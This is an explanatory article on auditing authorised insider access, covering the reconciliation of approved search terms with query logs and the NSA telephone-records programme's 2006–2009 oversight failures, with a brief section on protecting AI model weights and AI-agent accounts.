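# Auditing authorised internal access to sensitive data and AI model weights

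## What does it mean to audit access that was already authorised?

Organisations that hold sensitive records have to let some of their own people read them. An intelligence agency lets analysts search telephone records, a hospital lets nurses and doctors open patients' charts, and a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) lets engineers handle user conversations and the files that make up its models. Auditing authorised internal access means finding out, usually afterwards, whether the rules permitted each use of that access. The people being audited already have the organisation's consent to get in, unlike the outsiders with whom much of computer security is concerned. Someone with authorised access is usually called an insider, and the term also covers a software agent to which the organisation has given access.

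Auditing authorised access depends on the distinction between an authorised user and an authorised use. An authorised user is someone permitted to use a system, whatever they then do with it. An authorised use is a particular access by such a user for a purpose the rules permit. A password check shows only that the person at the keyboard knows the password to a valid account. It does not show whether that person's next search concerns a suspect or a former spouse.

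*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists misuse of privileged functions by authorised users, deliberate or not, as an ongoing concern alongside intruders who have taken over an account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted a federal computer-crime statute that applies when a person "exceeds authorized access". According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a lawyers' association, a person does this by taking information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to him, and not merely by obtaining available information from improper motives. The statute therefore leaves much of the policing of motives to other laws and to the organisation's own rules.

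### One search, from request to review

Suppose an investigative agency keeps a database of telephone calls, and its analysts may search for a number only after a supervisor has approved that number for a named case. On Monday 2 March, Dunne, an analyst on a fraud case, asks to search for 555-0142. She writes that a witness gave it as the number of the man who collected the money. The number is her selector, the term used to search a database. A selector can also be an e-mail address or a name. Her supervisor, Pryce, agrees that the request fits the case and approves it for thirty days. The system stores his decision as an approval record, which shows who approved an access, why and for how long.

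On Wednesday afternoon Dunne logs in, enters the number and gets back 37 calls. The database adds a line to its access log, the automatic record of who reached what, when, from where and with what request. The agency now holds two accounts of the same event:

| | Approval record | Access log |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Dunne, fraud team | account "rdunne" |
| Selector | 555-0142 | 555-0142 |
| Time | valid 2 March to 1 April | 4 March, 14:07 |
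| Place | (none) | workstation 18 |
| Approver | Pryce | (none) |
| Reason | number named by a witness in the fraud case | (none) |
| Result | (none) | 37 calls returned |

In April an auditor who works for neither Dunne nor Pryce does a reconciliation, comparing the month's access log with its approval records to find accesses that no approval covers. Dunne's search matches its approval, so it passes. If she had swapped two digits and searched for 555-0124, the auditor would have found an exception, which is a logged access with no matching valid approval. An exception is not necessarily a violation. Dunne may have mistyped, or Pryce may have approved the second number by phone and forgotten to record it. If the auditor finds a violation, the agency should order corrective action, meaning a change with an owner, a due date and a test for completion. For instance, it might require analysts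 to paste the number from the approval instead of typing it.

Access logs typically don't record the reason for access. Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, a copy of the NIST catalogue, requires a log entry to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of anyone involved, but not the reason for it. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, describe a hospital log at the University of Michigan whose main fields are the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action. Such a log shows who opened a patient's record, but the reason they opened it has to come from another source.

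### The person, the item and the reason

An auditor can try to verify that Dunne was permitted to use the database, that the agency had approved the number she searched for, and that her reason for searching was valid. These checks need different records and get harder in that order.

To check the person, the auditor needs the list of accounts, the record of who granted Dunne hers, and personnel records that show what job she held on 4 March. NIST tells organisations to require approval before anyone creates an account, and to notify the account's managers within a set period when its holder leaves, transfers or no longer needs the data. A failure can be purely clerical. For example, Dunne may have moved to the payroll office in February without anyone closing her account. The auditor can look this up if the personnel records are up to date, but the log identifies only the account, so a colleague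 who borrowed Dunne's password would leave the same entry as she would. The same problem can arise with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and credentials. An agent may work under its own account or under that of the engineer who started it. In the second case, the log alone may not show whether the engineer or the agent made the request.

The item is harder because it depends on two sets of records, which different people make at different times. The auditor needs the approval with its dates and a log entry that shows the selector exactly as Dunne entered it. Many logs are less precise. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google on limiting what staff can do, warns that an entry recording the start of an interactive session on a powerful system does not meaningfully show a reviewer what the user did there. It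 adds that a knowledgeable insider can easily get round many of the tools that record such sessions. The chapter recommends giving staff narrow tools that each do one thing and leave a precise log entry.

Some organisations have no item-by-item approvals to compare the log with. In a hospital, for example, no supervisor approves each chart before a nurse opens it. Fabbri and LeFevre explain that detailed access rules are very hard to keep current because residents and medical students may change departments as often as once a week, and that a rule that is too strict can interfere with care. As a result, many more staff can open a given record than have a legitimate reason to. An audit there consists almost entirely of checking whether each person had such a reason.

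Now suppose that Dunne's account is in order and the log shows that she searched the number Pryce approved, 555-0142. But the number belongs to Dunne's former husband, and no witness ever mentioned it. The checks on the person and the item would both pass. To catch the lie, the auditor needs records from outside the access system, such as the witness statement and the rest of the case file, and has to judge whether they support what Dunne wrote.

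Computer scientists have tried to build this judgement into software. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) surveys several such designs, including one that arranges purposes in a hierarchy and authorises each user for particular ones. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) separates two tests that such software must make: whether a user may perform an action on certain data for a given purpose, and whether that purpose can be achieved. The paper calls the first test "relatively easy and well-understood". It is easy because it accepts the stated purpose without checking it. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) objects that these systems typically equate a person's purpose with their role, which gives weak protection against anyone who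 claims a false purpose. Such a system would have allowed Dunne's search because she is a fraud analyst.

Better software would not entirely remove the difficulty. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, point out that an auditor sees only what people do, and that people can do the same thing for different purposes. The auditor can therefore never be sure of the purpose behind an act, but can sometimes rule one out. They imagine a physician who sends a patient's record to a private practice that he owns, which only analyses X-rays, and says he did it to reach a diagnosis. If he sent the record before anyone had taken an X-ray, the purpose cannot have been diagnosis. If he sent it afterwards, he may have wanted the diagnosis or the fee, and the order of events does not show which.

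Their general method is to work out which courses of action would best serve the permitted purpose, then check whether the logged behaviour could be part of any of them. This assumes that the person plans well, so an honest but muddled physician might fail the test. The check can prove some violations, but a pass shows only that the search was consistent with a permitted purpose, and the auditor may be unable to establish more than that.

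Organisations can make auditing easier by requiring reasons for access that someone can test. CERT NZ, New Zealand's cyber-security agency, advises in *Enforcing the principle of least privilege* that organisations tie administrative access to a specific action and record the justification, since a later review could use the list. Google goes further, according to Barrett and colleagues, and attaches a bug, ticket or customer case number to the log entry instead of free text. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, a program can then check whether the details belong to the customer who opened the case. A person must still judge whether the worker needed them to solve the customer's problem.

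### Blocking an access and finding it afterwards

The agency could have built its database to refuse any selector without a current approval. Dunne's swapped digits would then have produced an error message on Wednesday instead of an exception in April. A preventive control blocks an improper access before it happens, and a detective control, such as the April review, finds one afterwards. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rules that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal managers, uses the same terms. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. It adds that the value of a detective control depends on how promptly someone corrects what it finds.

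Preventive controls are good at checking who is asking and which item they want, because software can look up both before it runs a search. They are much less able to check the reason, as Dunne's former husband would discover. They can also do harm, because a system that wrongly refuses a nurse may delay treatment. Many systems therefore include a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses authorisation in an emergency, so that only the later review can catch misuse.

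GAO wants managers to strengthen and speed up detective controls where they cannot put a preventive control in place, but it expects such situations to be rare. They seem closer to normal in hospitals. Fabbri and LeFevre report that hospitals often log access in the hope of catching misuse later, instead of blocking access. The Michigan system collected over 4 million log entries in one week. No compliance office can read that many, so a hospital that relies on its log also depends on how it chooses which entries to examine.

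Both sorts of control fail if one person performs every step. If Dunne could approve her own requests, reconciliation would find a valid approval for every search she made. Separation of duties is the rule that whoever approves an access may not also carry it out. NIST applies the rule to the log as well, saying that staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. An administrator with both jobs could grant himself access and then tamper with the evidence. GAO states that separation of duties cannot absolutely prevent abuse, because two employees may collude. It can also fail without collusion if Pryce approves Dunne's requests without reading them, since only Dunne has then judged whether the access is justified.

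Choosing a reviewer also involves a compromise between knowledge of the work and independence. Barrett and colleagues observe that an auditor has to know what an action does and, ideally, why the person needed to do it, so the best-placed auditor is usually a teammate or manager. That reviewer may also be the person's friend. An outsider is less close to the person but knows less about the work, and may want the organisation to hire them again. Google divides the task. Teams mostly review their own breakglass use, while a central group that can see across teams looks for security breaches.

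### Why model weights differ from a database

User conversations at an AI developer are records, and the checks apply to them much as they do to telephone calls. Model weights are a different kind of asset. CFG's *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a think-tank report on models whose developers publish the weights for download, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it. The weights are stored in computer files, and a developer saves many versions, called checkpoints, during training. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

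Dunne's search returned 37 calls from a database that might hold billions. To copy a large part of it, she would need either a great many searches, each logged separately, or a bulk export, which is the closest database equivalent to copying weights. Someone who copies a weights file takes the whole asset at once, and the log may show a single entry.

Neither an analyst's reading of a record nor the theft of model weights can be undone, but the two differ in how much has been lost by the time anyone checks. *Beyond the Binary* notes that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further). There is no reason to expect a stolen copy to be easier to recover or keep safe.

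An auditor learns little from checking which item was accessed when that item is a model checkpoint, because approval to read a checkpoint covers all of it. An engineer who tests a model has to load its weights, and an engineer who copies them to a private drive reads the same file from the same account, perhaps under the same approval. The two differ in where the data went, so they may look identical in a log that records the request but not the destination.

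If someone copied the weights in March, a review in April would also come too late to get them back. GAO's advice to match the strength of a control to the likelihood and size of the harm therefore favours prevention more heavily for weights than for single records. One preventive control is to give nobody permanent access to read highly sensitive data, as in the example classification from Barrett and colleagues. Another is to let staff query a model through an interface that returns its answers without giving them the weights.

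## How are approved search terms reconciled with the query log?

Comparing the query log with a list of approvals is most useful where someone has to approve each search term in advance. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had such a rule for its archive of American telephone records. The programme ran from 2006 until a new statute ended it on 28 November 2015, according to the NSA (2016). In the programme's first weeks, the agency's inspector general reviewed the controls on searching and recommended reconciling the log with the approved terms, because nobody was doing so routinely.

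### The court's rules for searching

The archive held the two numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not what anyone said. Telephone companies delivered new records every day under an order of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and authorises surveillance for intelligence purposes. The court expected the vast majority of the calls to be within the United States or between the United States and abroad, so most of the records would concern people nobody suspected of anything. The court allowed the agency to collect the records in bulk but restricted how analysts could search them.

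The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court set out the restrictions in *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order* (2006). An analyst could start only from a known telephone number, and only if facts gave rise to a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with particular targets, whose names are blacked out in the published copy. The test was the practical judgement of reasonable and prudent people. "Articulable" means that someone must be able to state the facts, so a hunch is not enough. If an American was thought to use the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activities protected by the First Amendment, such as speech or worship.

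Each approved number served as a "seed" for contact chaining, in which software lists the numbers in contact with the seed and can then list those numbers' contacts. One search could therefore reveal many people's calls, so a single mistaken seed was serious.

The court named seven people who could approve a search: a programme manager, the chief and deputy chief of a counterterrorism analysis division, and four of its shift coordinators. The agency's general counsel's office also had to approve any number that an American was believed to use. Whenever someone accessed the archive, the system had to record the user's login, the IP address (the network address of the computer), the date and time, and the retrieval request. That office also had to monitor whether this logging worked, and the Department of Justice had to review a sample of the written justifications at least every 90 days.

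The agency would therefore hold both an approval record and an access log. The court told managers to establish suitable controls, such as audit and review procedures, but did not tell anyone to compare the two sets of records.

In its first report to the court, which covered 24 May to 2 August 2006, the NSA counted 199 proposed numbers, of which it approved 153 and refused 46. The lawyers received 108 of them and refused nine. Analysts also discarded some weak candidates before making a formal request, so the 23 per cent refusal rate probably understates the screening. These figures cover only approval decisions, so an analyst could still have searched for one of the 46 refused numbers.

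### What the inspector general found

The court gave the inspector general and the general counsel 45 days to assess the controls. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *FISA Court Order* (2006), a short memorandum of 10 July, called them "adequate" but said the agency should add three more. The general counsel agreed that they were adequate, and the agency's director sent the memorandum to the Attorney General a week later. The detailed version, report ST-06-0018, followed on 5 September and is reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009).

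"Adequate" described the design of the controls. The auditors interviewed staff and read documents between 24 May and 8 July, but they did not do the full testing needed to judge whether the controls worked, such as checking a month of searches for matching approvals.

The system logged every search, as the court required, but the log was not in a usable format, and managers did not routinely use it to check which numbers analysts had searched. The agency also had no way to stop an authorised analyst from searching, by mistake or on purpose, for a number that failed the court's test. The system would therefore accept a mistyped number, and the error could easily go unnoticed.

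All seven approvers could also run searches. The court had named the programme manager as one of the seven, but the agency had transferred that authority to a fifth shift coordinator. The inspector general accepted the transfer because the number of approvers had not changed. An auditor who took the list of valid approvers from the court order would still have rejected every approval by the fifth coordinator.

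The inspector general also observed that approvals did not expire. The court had set no limit, and the agency had no policy of checking whether a number approved months earlier still met the standard. He asked for a policy decision on this but did not make it one of his formal recommendations, which were to:

- keep out data that the court had not authorised, since some credit card numbers and names had arrived with the call records;
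- separate the authority to approve a search from the ability to run one;
- periodically reconcile the approved numbers with the log of numbers searched.

Managers agreed with all three findings. They had already begun to block the unauthorised data and expected to finish by 8 September. They said they could not separate the duties because the agency could not duplicate the posts within its staffing limits. They added that shift coordinators had to be the most experienced analysts and were the most senior people on each shift, so barring them from searching would waste that experience. Managers offered instead to have the agency's compliance office regularly review the approvers' own searches in the log. The inspector general called this "not ideal" but accepted it because of the staff shortage.

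The shortage was real, and it was a reason not to make approver and searcher separate jobs. But a narrower rule would have let coordinators do both jobs as long as they never did both for the same search. With seven approvers, a coordinator could have asked another to approve the request, though this would have caused some delay when only one was on duty. The managers' memorandum does not discuss this option.

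The memorandum pointed to an existing safeguard, the lawyers' approval of numbers that Americans were believed to use. That safeguard depended on the coordinator sending the number to the lawyers, and the system would not stop a search if he had not. A similar lapse occurred years later under a different surveillance law. *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, an article by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, describes an NSA analyst who ran daily searches for several weeks before discovering that the general counsel had not approved them. The analyst reported the lapse voluntarily, and it appears in an inspector general's review of searches made in early 2019.

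To reconcile approved search terms with the query log, managers promised a better log and automated reports by 28 February 2007 if the agency lent them two programmers for six to nine months. They were still negotiating with the compliance office over whether it would do the work. The substitute for separating duties needed the same software and office, so both promises would fail if the programmers did not arrive. The inspector general told managers to inform him promptly if that happened and to propose another plan. In early 2009, after improper searches were discovered, the agency was checking every search since 1 November 2008 for unapproved numbers, according to a declaration quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Section 215 Dragnet Document Dump Part II* (2013), a post on a national-security blog.

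### The procedure

The managers' plan was for reports that would trace each search from the person who requested it to the approver and on to any resulting intelligence report, and would automatically identify searches without approval. The fields that the court required are nearly enough to do this. An auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Collect the log entries for the period and every approval that was in force at any time during it, including approvals granted earlier. Discard any approval by someone who had no authority to give it on that date.
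2. Normalise the selectors, which means rewriting them in one standard form. For telephone numbers this involves removing spaces, brackets and hyphens and adding any missing country code.
3. Look for an approval that matches each log entry on selector, user and time, and check that the approver and the searcher are different people.
4. List the entries with no match as exceptions, each with the closest approval and the condition that failed, so that an investigator knows where to begin.
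5. Compare the accounts that can currently reach the database with the list of people who are permitted to use it.

Approvals can be hard to collect because they may not all be in one place. The NSA treated 177 American numbers as approved without a decision by its own officials, because the court had already authorised electronic surveillance of them. An auditor who checked only the officials' decisions would have reported any search for those numbers as an exception.

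If the auditor normalises search terms too little, the same number typed in two ways produces a false exception. Normalising too much, for example by ignoring country codes, may match a search for a number in one country to an approval for a number in another. The safe rule is to remove only differences that could never distinguish one selector from another.

The matching condition can be stated exactly. Let *l* be a log entry in which account *u* searched for selector *q* at time *t*. Let *a* be an approval by person *p* that allows the people in the set *U* to search for selector *s* from time *b* until time *e*. Write norm() for the normalising step and person() for the person behind an account. Then:

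match(*l*, *a*) is true when norm(*q*) = norm(*s*), and person(*u*) ∈ *U*, and *b* ≤ *t* < *e*, and *p* ≠ person(*u*).

If *L* is the set of log entries and *A* the set of approvals, then:

exceptions = { *l* ∈ *L* : no *a* ∈ *A* makes match(*l*, *a*) true }

A single approval has to meet all four conditions. Suppose Dunne's approval for a number has expired and a colleague has a current one for the same number. A program that checked the conditions separately would wrongly pass her search, because Dunne once had approval and a current approval exists.

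The start time *b* should be when the system stored the approval. If the approver types in the date instead, he can backdate it to cover an unapproved search. The end time *e* should be when the approval expired or was withdrawn, whichever came first. NSA's *Report to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board 2Q FY 2011* (2011), a list of violations for a presidential oversight body, includes the case of an analyst who searched for a valid target's selector after the agency had withdrawn that selector from surveillance. Approvals for the telephone archive in 2006 did not expire, so *e* was in effect infinite.

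The set *U* depends on how the organisation grants approval. An approval may cover one analyst, as Dunne's did, or everyone cleared to use the database. In the second case, the auditor needs to know who was cleared on the day of the search. The function person() is needed because one person may have several accounts. If an engineer runs an AI agent, person() should return the engineer for the agent's account as well. Otherwise she could approve the agent's requests and get around the rule against self-approval.

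### A worked example

Return to the invented agency where Pryce approves searches for Dunne, the fraud analyst. A second analyst, Hale, also works for him. Approvals last thirty days. Suppose that these five were in force at some time in March:

| Approval | Selector | Searcher | Approver | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 555-0142 | Dunne | Pryce | 2 March, 10:00 | 1 April, 10:00 |
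| A2 | 555-0177 | Hale | Pryce | 3 March, 11:00 | 2 April, 11:00 |
| A3 | 555-0119 | Dunne | Pryce | 9 March, 15:20 | 8 April, 15:20 |
| A4 | 555-0163 | Hale | Pryce | 5 February, 09:00 | 7 March, 09:00 |
| A5 | 555-0188 | Pryce | Pryce | 12 March, 16:00 | 11 April, 16:00 |

The log for the month has eight entries, and the last column gives the result of the matching:

| Entry | Time | Account | Request | Result |
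|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 March, 14:07 | rdunne | 555-0142 | matches A1 |
| L2 | 4 March, 15:31 | thale | 5550177 | matches A2 after normalisation |
| L3 | 6 March, 10:12 | thale | 555-0163 | matches A4 |
| L4 | 9 March, 14:50 | rdunne | 555-0119 | exception: 30 minutes before A3 began |
| L5 | 9 March, 15:45 | rdunne | 555-0119 | matches A3 |
| L6 | 10 March, 09:05 | thale | 555-0163 | exception: three days after A4 ended |
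| L7 | 12 March, 16:10 | jpryce | 555-0188 | exception: Pryce approved his own search |
| L8 | 16 March, 11:40 | rdunne | 555-0142 | matches A1 |

Five entries match and three are exceptions. Hale left out the hyphen in L2, so an exact text comparison would have produced a fourth exception. L3 matches only because the auditor included approvals from February.

Any of the three exceptions may have an innocent explanation. For example, Pryce may have approved L4 by phone before he entered A3. The auditor should ask the people involved what happened and check their answers against other records, such as the phone log or the case file.

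The example also shows why comparing two lists of numbers, the most literal reading of the inspector general's recommendation, is not enough. All eight requests were for numbers on the approval list. A program that compared only the numbers, without normalising them, would flag the missing hyphen in L2 and pass all three real exceptions. It would still catch a number that nobody had approved, such as one Dunne might have searched for by swapping two digits.

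The result also depends on the organisation's rules. The NSA's approvals in 2006 had no end date, and the court had not forbidden approvers to search for numbers they had approved themselves. Under those rules, L6 and L7 would have been compliant, and only L4 would still have been flagged. Reconciliation can only find breaches of existing rules, so the lack of rules on expiry and self-approval, which the inspector general raised, limited what his reconciliation could find.

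Checking the accounts can reveal a problem that does not appear in the log. Suppose the database accepts logins from rdunne, thale, jpryce and kreid, and Reid left the agency in January. Nobody has used Reid's account since, so it appears in none of the eight entries, but anyone who knows the password could still log in. The NSA's compliance office planned to review its list of authorised analysts every week, according to a document attached to the Department of Justice filing. With weekly reviews, a leaver's account would stay open for about a week at most.

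Checks on searches also need a fixed schedule. The court at first asked the inspector general, the general counsel and the compliance office to review the programme "periodically". In November 2006 it changed this to at least every 90 days, according to *In re Application of the FBI for an Order Requiring the Production*, a law-school summary of the case from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A monthly reconciliation would limit the delay in finding a mismatch to weeks, and an automated one could run every night.

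The auditor also needs to record each reconciliation, including the entries examined, the approvals used and the decision on each exception. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a month with no reported problems was actually checked. In the NSA's sister programme for internet records, the agency's lawyers made spot checks. emptywheel's *The Internet Dragnet Was a Clusterfuck … and NSA Didn't Care* reports that the inspector general judged those checks "largely ineffective" because they had no set method, and that the lawyers had not written them up.

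### Reconciliation on real logs

The NSA was still having trouble with log formats nine years after the first report. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the Special Study of NSA Controls* (2016) examined searches for the telephone numbers and e-mail addresses of Americans abroad whom the agency had legal permission to target. That permission could last as little as 90 days, so the date of each search mattered. The agency could not reliably pick out the relevant searches because not all of its databases sent their records to the central logging system in the correct format.

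The inspector general's staff worked with the agency's engineers to extract the records for January to March 2015. They then wrote their own automated process to flag possible violations. It found searches outside the authorised periods, and searches for Americans' selectors in a collection of internet data where the rules prohibited such searches. The published copy blacks out the totals but shows that the compliance office had previously found only two of the violations.

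Before then, the NSA's compliance office had checked random samples of searches from across the agency, and other auditors had reviewed the searches of the teams assigned to them. These reviews were not designed to test whether searches complied with these particular laws, and they missed almost everything that the automated comparison found. This is the best evidence in the NSA's published records that reconciliation catches violations that other reviews miss, though it covers only three months and one kind of target.

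The study found that some violations happened because analysts had not checked a target's status before searching. The agency relied largely on analysts to do this by hand before each search. Other violations happened because the software automatically included every collection the analyst was entitled to search, and the analyst had not removed the prohibited one. The compliance office agreed to run the inspector general's process periodically.

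Manual checking may be enough while a system has few users. emptywheel's *2011 Internet Dragnet Audit Didn't Find Significant Violation Reported to IOB* summarises the inspector general's reviews of the telephone archive during 2010. He found the controls adequate, but warned that manually monitoring how information left the archive would become unworkable if analysts used it more.

A system that blocked unapproved searches would leave fewer to find through reconciliation. The NSA was slow to build one for some of its other data. Defense One (2019) reported that the agency's inspector general had found it still lacked "a necessary system control" for searches under Section 702, a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, and so remained at risk of running searches that broke the rules. Periodic reconciliation is still worth doing with a block in place, because it tests whether the block works.

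### What a clean result proves

If reconciliation produces no exceptions, every search in the log had an approval that came from someone other than the searcher, was in force at the time, and covered that selector and account. This rules out mistyped numbers, lapsed approvals and searches made before approval, as long as both sets of records are accurate. Because a computer does the matching, an auditor can check every search instead of a sample.

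Reconciliation cannot detect access that the log does not cover. The NSA had a team of four "data integrity" analysts who checked the quality of telephone records and wrote the software that loaded them into the archive. The agency told the court that these analysts did not search the archive for intelligence purposes. But reconciling the archive's log would not have shown what they looked at, because they worked on the data before it entered the archive. The same problem arises if an insider can delete entries from the log.

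A search can also use an approved selector and still go too far. NSA's *CY2009 Annual IOB Report* lists two violations of the telephone-records order. In one, the number did not meet the standard of suspicion. In the other, an analyst exceeded the limits on contact chaining, which comparing selectors could not detect. An analyst in the 2011 list searched for a valid target without excluding the dates when the target had been in the United States, but remembered and deleted the search before any results came back. The search may have been run at an acceptable time, since the mistake was in the dates of the communications requested.

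Auditors can deal with some of these cases by adding a condition on scope. A search passes only if everything requested, including the collections, date range and number of steps in the chain, falls within the approval. Both records must then contain these details in a form that a program can compare. "Investigate this number" would be too vague an approval.

Comparing approved terms with the query log does not check the reason for a search, as in the case of Dunne's former husband. The court dealt with this separately by having the Department of Justice read a sample of the justifications.

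The comparison also doesn't show what an analyst did with the results. The reports that NSA managers promised in 2006 would have helped, because they were to link each request to any intelligence report that came out of it. Such links can also help check the log itself. If an intelligence report quotes calls from the archive that no logged search could have produced, either an entry is missing or someone reached the data by another route.

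## How did unapproved phone numbers go undetected at the NSA until 2009?

From May 2006, an NSA program compared new call records entering the agency's archive of American telephone records with a long list of numbers. Nobody had approved most of those numbers under the court's standard of reasonable, articulable suspicion. The agency did not regard the comparison as a search, so checking searches against approvals would have missed it. Government lawyers noticed the problem in January 2009. That month, the agency also reported that two analysts had been running ordinary searches on unapproved numbers, which such a check would have caught.

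### The alert list

The NSA had built the program before the court's first order, to help analysts decide which incoming call records to look at first. Its list of numbers was called the alert list. Keith Alexander, the agency's director, described how the program worked in a declaration attached to the Department of Justice's February 2009 filing. It looked for contact between a foreign number of interest to counterterrorism analysts and any number in the United States, or between an American number linked to a foreign target and any foreign number. When it found a match, it alerted an analyst.

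If the listed number had approval, the software automatically ran contact chaining from it in the archive. If it did not, the analyst could ask for a decision on whether it met the court's standard, and no chaining took place in the archive until someone approved the number. The software could still chain from an unapproved number in other NSA collections that the court's rule did not cover.

The alert list therefore could not start a chain in the archive from an unapproved number. But the alert still showed analysts that the number had been in contact with a number in the United States. The software hid the American number at first, but displayed it from January 2008 because managers thought this would help analysts prioritise.

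On 15 January 2009 the alert list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935 (about 11 per cent) had approval. The other 15,900 included numbers that nobody had assessed and some that NSA staff had judged not to meet the standard.

The agency also kept a "station table", a record of every decision on whether a number met the standard. The chaining software relied on it to tell which numbers could serve as seeds. In an end-to-end review of the programme finished in June 2009, the NSA (2009) gave the size of both lists in the middle of January:

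| | Alert list | Station table |
|---|---|---|
| Use | comparing with new call records | recording approval decisions |
| Approved numbers | 1,935 | about 27,000 |
| Unapproved numbers | 15,900 | about 63,000 |
| Total | 17,835 | about 90,000 |

The agency confused the two lists in its reports to the court. The first report, in August 2006, said that the alert list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it met the standard. The December 2008 report gave the total as 27,090. Both figures were the number of approved entries in the station table. Counting the alert list in the winter of 2008 would probably have shown that the reported figure was far too high. Looking up each number on the alert list in the station table would have revealed the more serious problem that most had no approval. The agency held both lists, so it could have done this check without the query log.

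The mistake began when a lawyer in the general counsel's office drafted the first report. The lawyer sent the draft to colleagues on 12 August 2006 and asked them to check that everything in it was true. The main reviewer on the operations side thought the description left out one part of the alert list but was legally correct, because chaining still required approval. Later reports repeated the description for more than two years.

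### The meaning of "archived data"

The court's order required an approved number for "access to the archived data". At the NSA, archived data normally meant records already stored in the databases that analysts searched. The alert program compared call records as they arrived, before they were stored, so on this reading the rule applied to chaining in the stored records but not to the comparison.

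NSA lawyers agreed to procedures based on this reading on 25 May 2006, the day after the court's first order. The procedures made clear that the program would compare listed numbers with incoming records, but did not expressly state that some of those numbers lacked approval. The lawyer who reviewed them added a reminder that analysts needed an approved number to access the archive, and a footnote quoting the rule. According to Alexander, neither the lawyers nor the operations staff seem to have thought the unapproved numbers needed close study.

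The word "archived" gives this reading some support, but the result is odd. An analyst needed approval to search the stored records for calls from a foreign number to the United States. The alert program could check the same calls for that number without approval, as long as it did so before the agency stored them. In its first report to the court, the agency also described the alerts as "automated queries", which is hard to reconcile with the view that the rule on querying did not apply.

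In February 2009 the government gave up this reading and conceded that the court's orders had not authorised the alert list as the agency ran it, and that the agency had described the list inaccurately. But it argued that the court should not hold anyone in contempt, because criminal contempt requires a wilful violation. It said that the operations staff had followed their lawyers' advice and that the lawyers had been trying to comply with the order. Alexander added that he had found no sign that anyone had deliberately misled the court or withheld information from the programme's overseers.

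The documents fit this defence fairly well. Someone planning to deceive a court would be unlikely to ask colleagues to check the draft for errors. However, Alexander listed eleven people who knew, or may have known, about the unapproved numbers before the Department of Justice found out, and five of them were on the distribution list for the reports. He cautioned that receiving a report does not show that a person was familiar with its contents. Confusion seems more likely than deception, though almost all the evidence comes from the NSA itself.

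### Why the reviewers missed it

The court had told three NSA offices to review the programme, and it asked why none of them had found the problem. Alexander replied that they had concentrated on how officials approved numbers, what data arrived, and how analysts searched the stored records. The offices had interpreted "archived data" the same way as the people they were checking.

The inspector general came closest to detecting the unapproved numbers. In April 2006, before the first order, his office suggested that any order should spell out the alert process, but the operations staff did not act on this. When he reviewed the controls later that year, he concentrated on searches of the archive because the operations staff had told his office in writing that the numbers on the alert list were approved. If the proportion of approved numbers was similar to that in 2009, checking a sample of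 twenty from the list would very probably have shown that the staff's statement was wrong.

Alexander also said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The oversight and operations staff had met monthly to discuss this and other sensitive programmes, but in January 2008 managers cancelled the meetings, judging them no longer necessary.

Department of Justice lawyers attended at least eight oversight sessions where, as far as NSA records show, nobody raised the alert process. At another session, on 9 January 2009, the lawyers asked how the process worked and noticed that the answer did not match the reports to the court. The NSA confirmed most of their understanding by e-mail on 14 January, and the lawyers notified the court the next day.

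The agency's first attempt to fix the problem failed. It meant to load a new alert list containing only approved numbers, but mistakenly loaded all the approved entries in the station table. About 600 of these were American numbers that the general counsel's office had never reviewed, even though the court required it to, and 46 of them generated alerts. The agency shut the process down on 24 January.

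The NSA also reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the archive since 2006, and found none that had used an unapproved number as a seed. In one case, though, an alert on an unapproved number had led a supervisor to assess and approve it. The chaining that followed gave the FBI eleven new telephone numbers. The agency could therefore say that the seed was approved when it was used, although the lead came from a comparison the court had not authorised.

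### The 280 searches

Between about 10 December 2008 and 23 January 2009, two analysts ran 280 searches of the archive using unapproved numbers. They had received access only on 11 and 12 December. A spot check found the searches, according to a second declaration by Alexander quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread*. Until mid-January 2009, the agency's audits had been either spot checks or reviews of a single day's searches. The agency then withdrew the two analysts' access and began to check every search made since 1 November 2008.

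By the end of that audit, the agency had identified three analysts and 14 unapproved numbers, so the 280 searches must have used the same few numbers repeatedly. According to the NSA's review, none of the 14 was associated with an American, and the analysts did not realise they were searching the telephone archive. The agency concluded from their other searches at the time that they thought they were using other collections, which had no such approval rule. This is plausible because the same tools could access both kinds of data.

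These searches were much easier to detect than the alert list. They were ordinary searches of a system that logged every search, and the numbers were missing from the list of approvals. Comparing the log with that list every night would have flagged the searches within a day, but they went on for up to six weeks.

### Whether the agency carried out the 2006 recommendation

The court had asked Alexander to describe fully how each office had carried out its oversight, but in his first declaration he did not report the automated reconciliation that managers had promised by 28 February 2007. He wrote that the inspector general had asked for and evaluated progress on his own recommendations, but did not give the inspector general's conclusions. He also wrote that regular spot checks of searches began in August 2008, almost eighteen months after the deadline.

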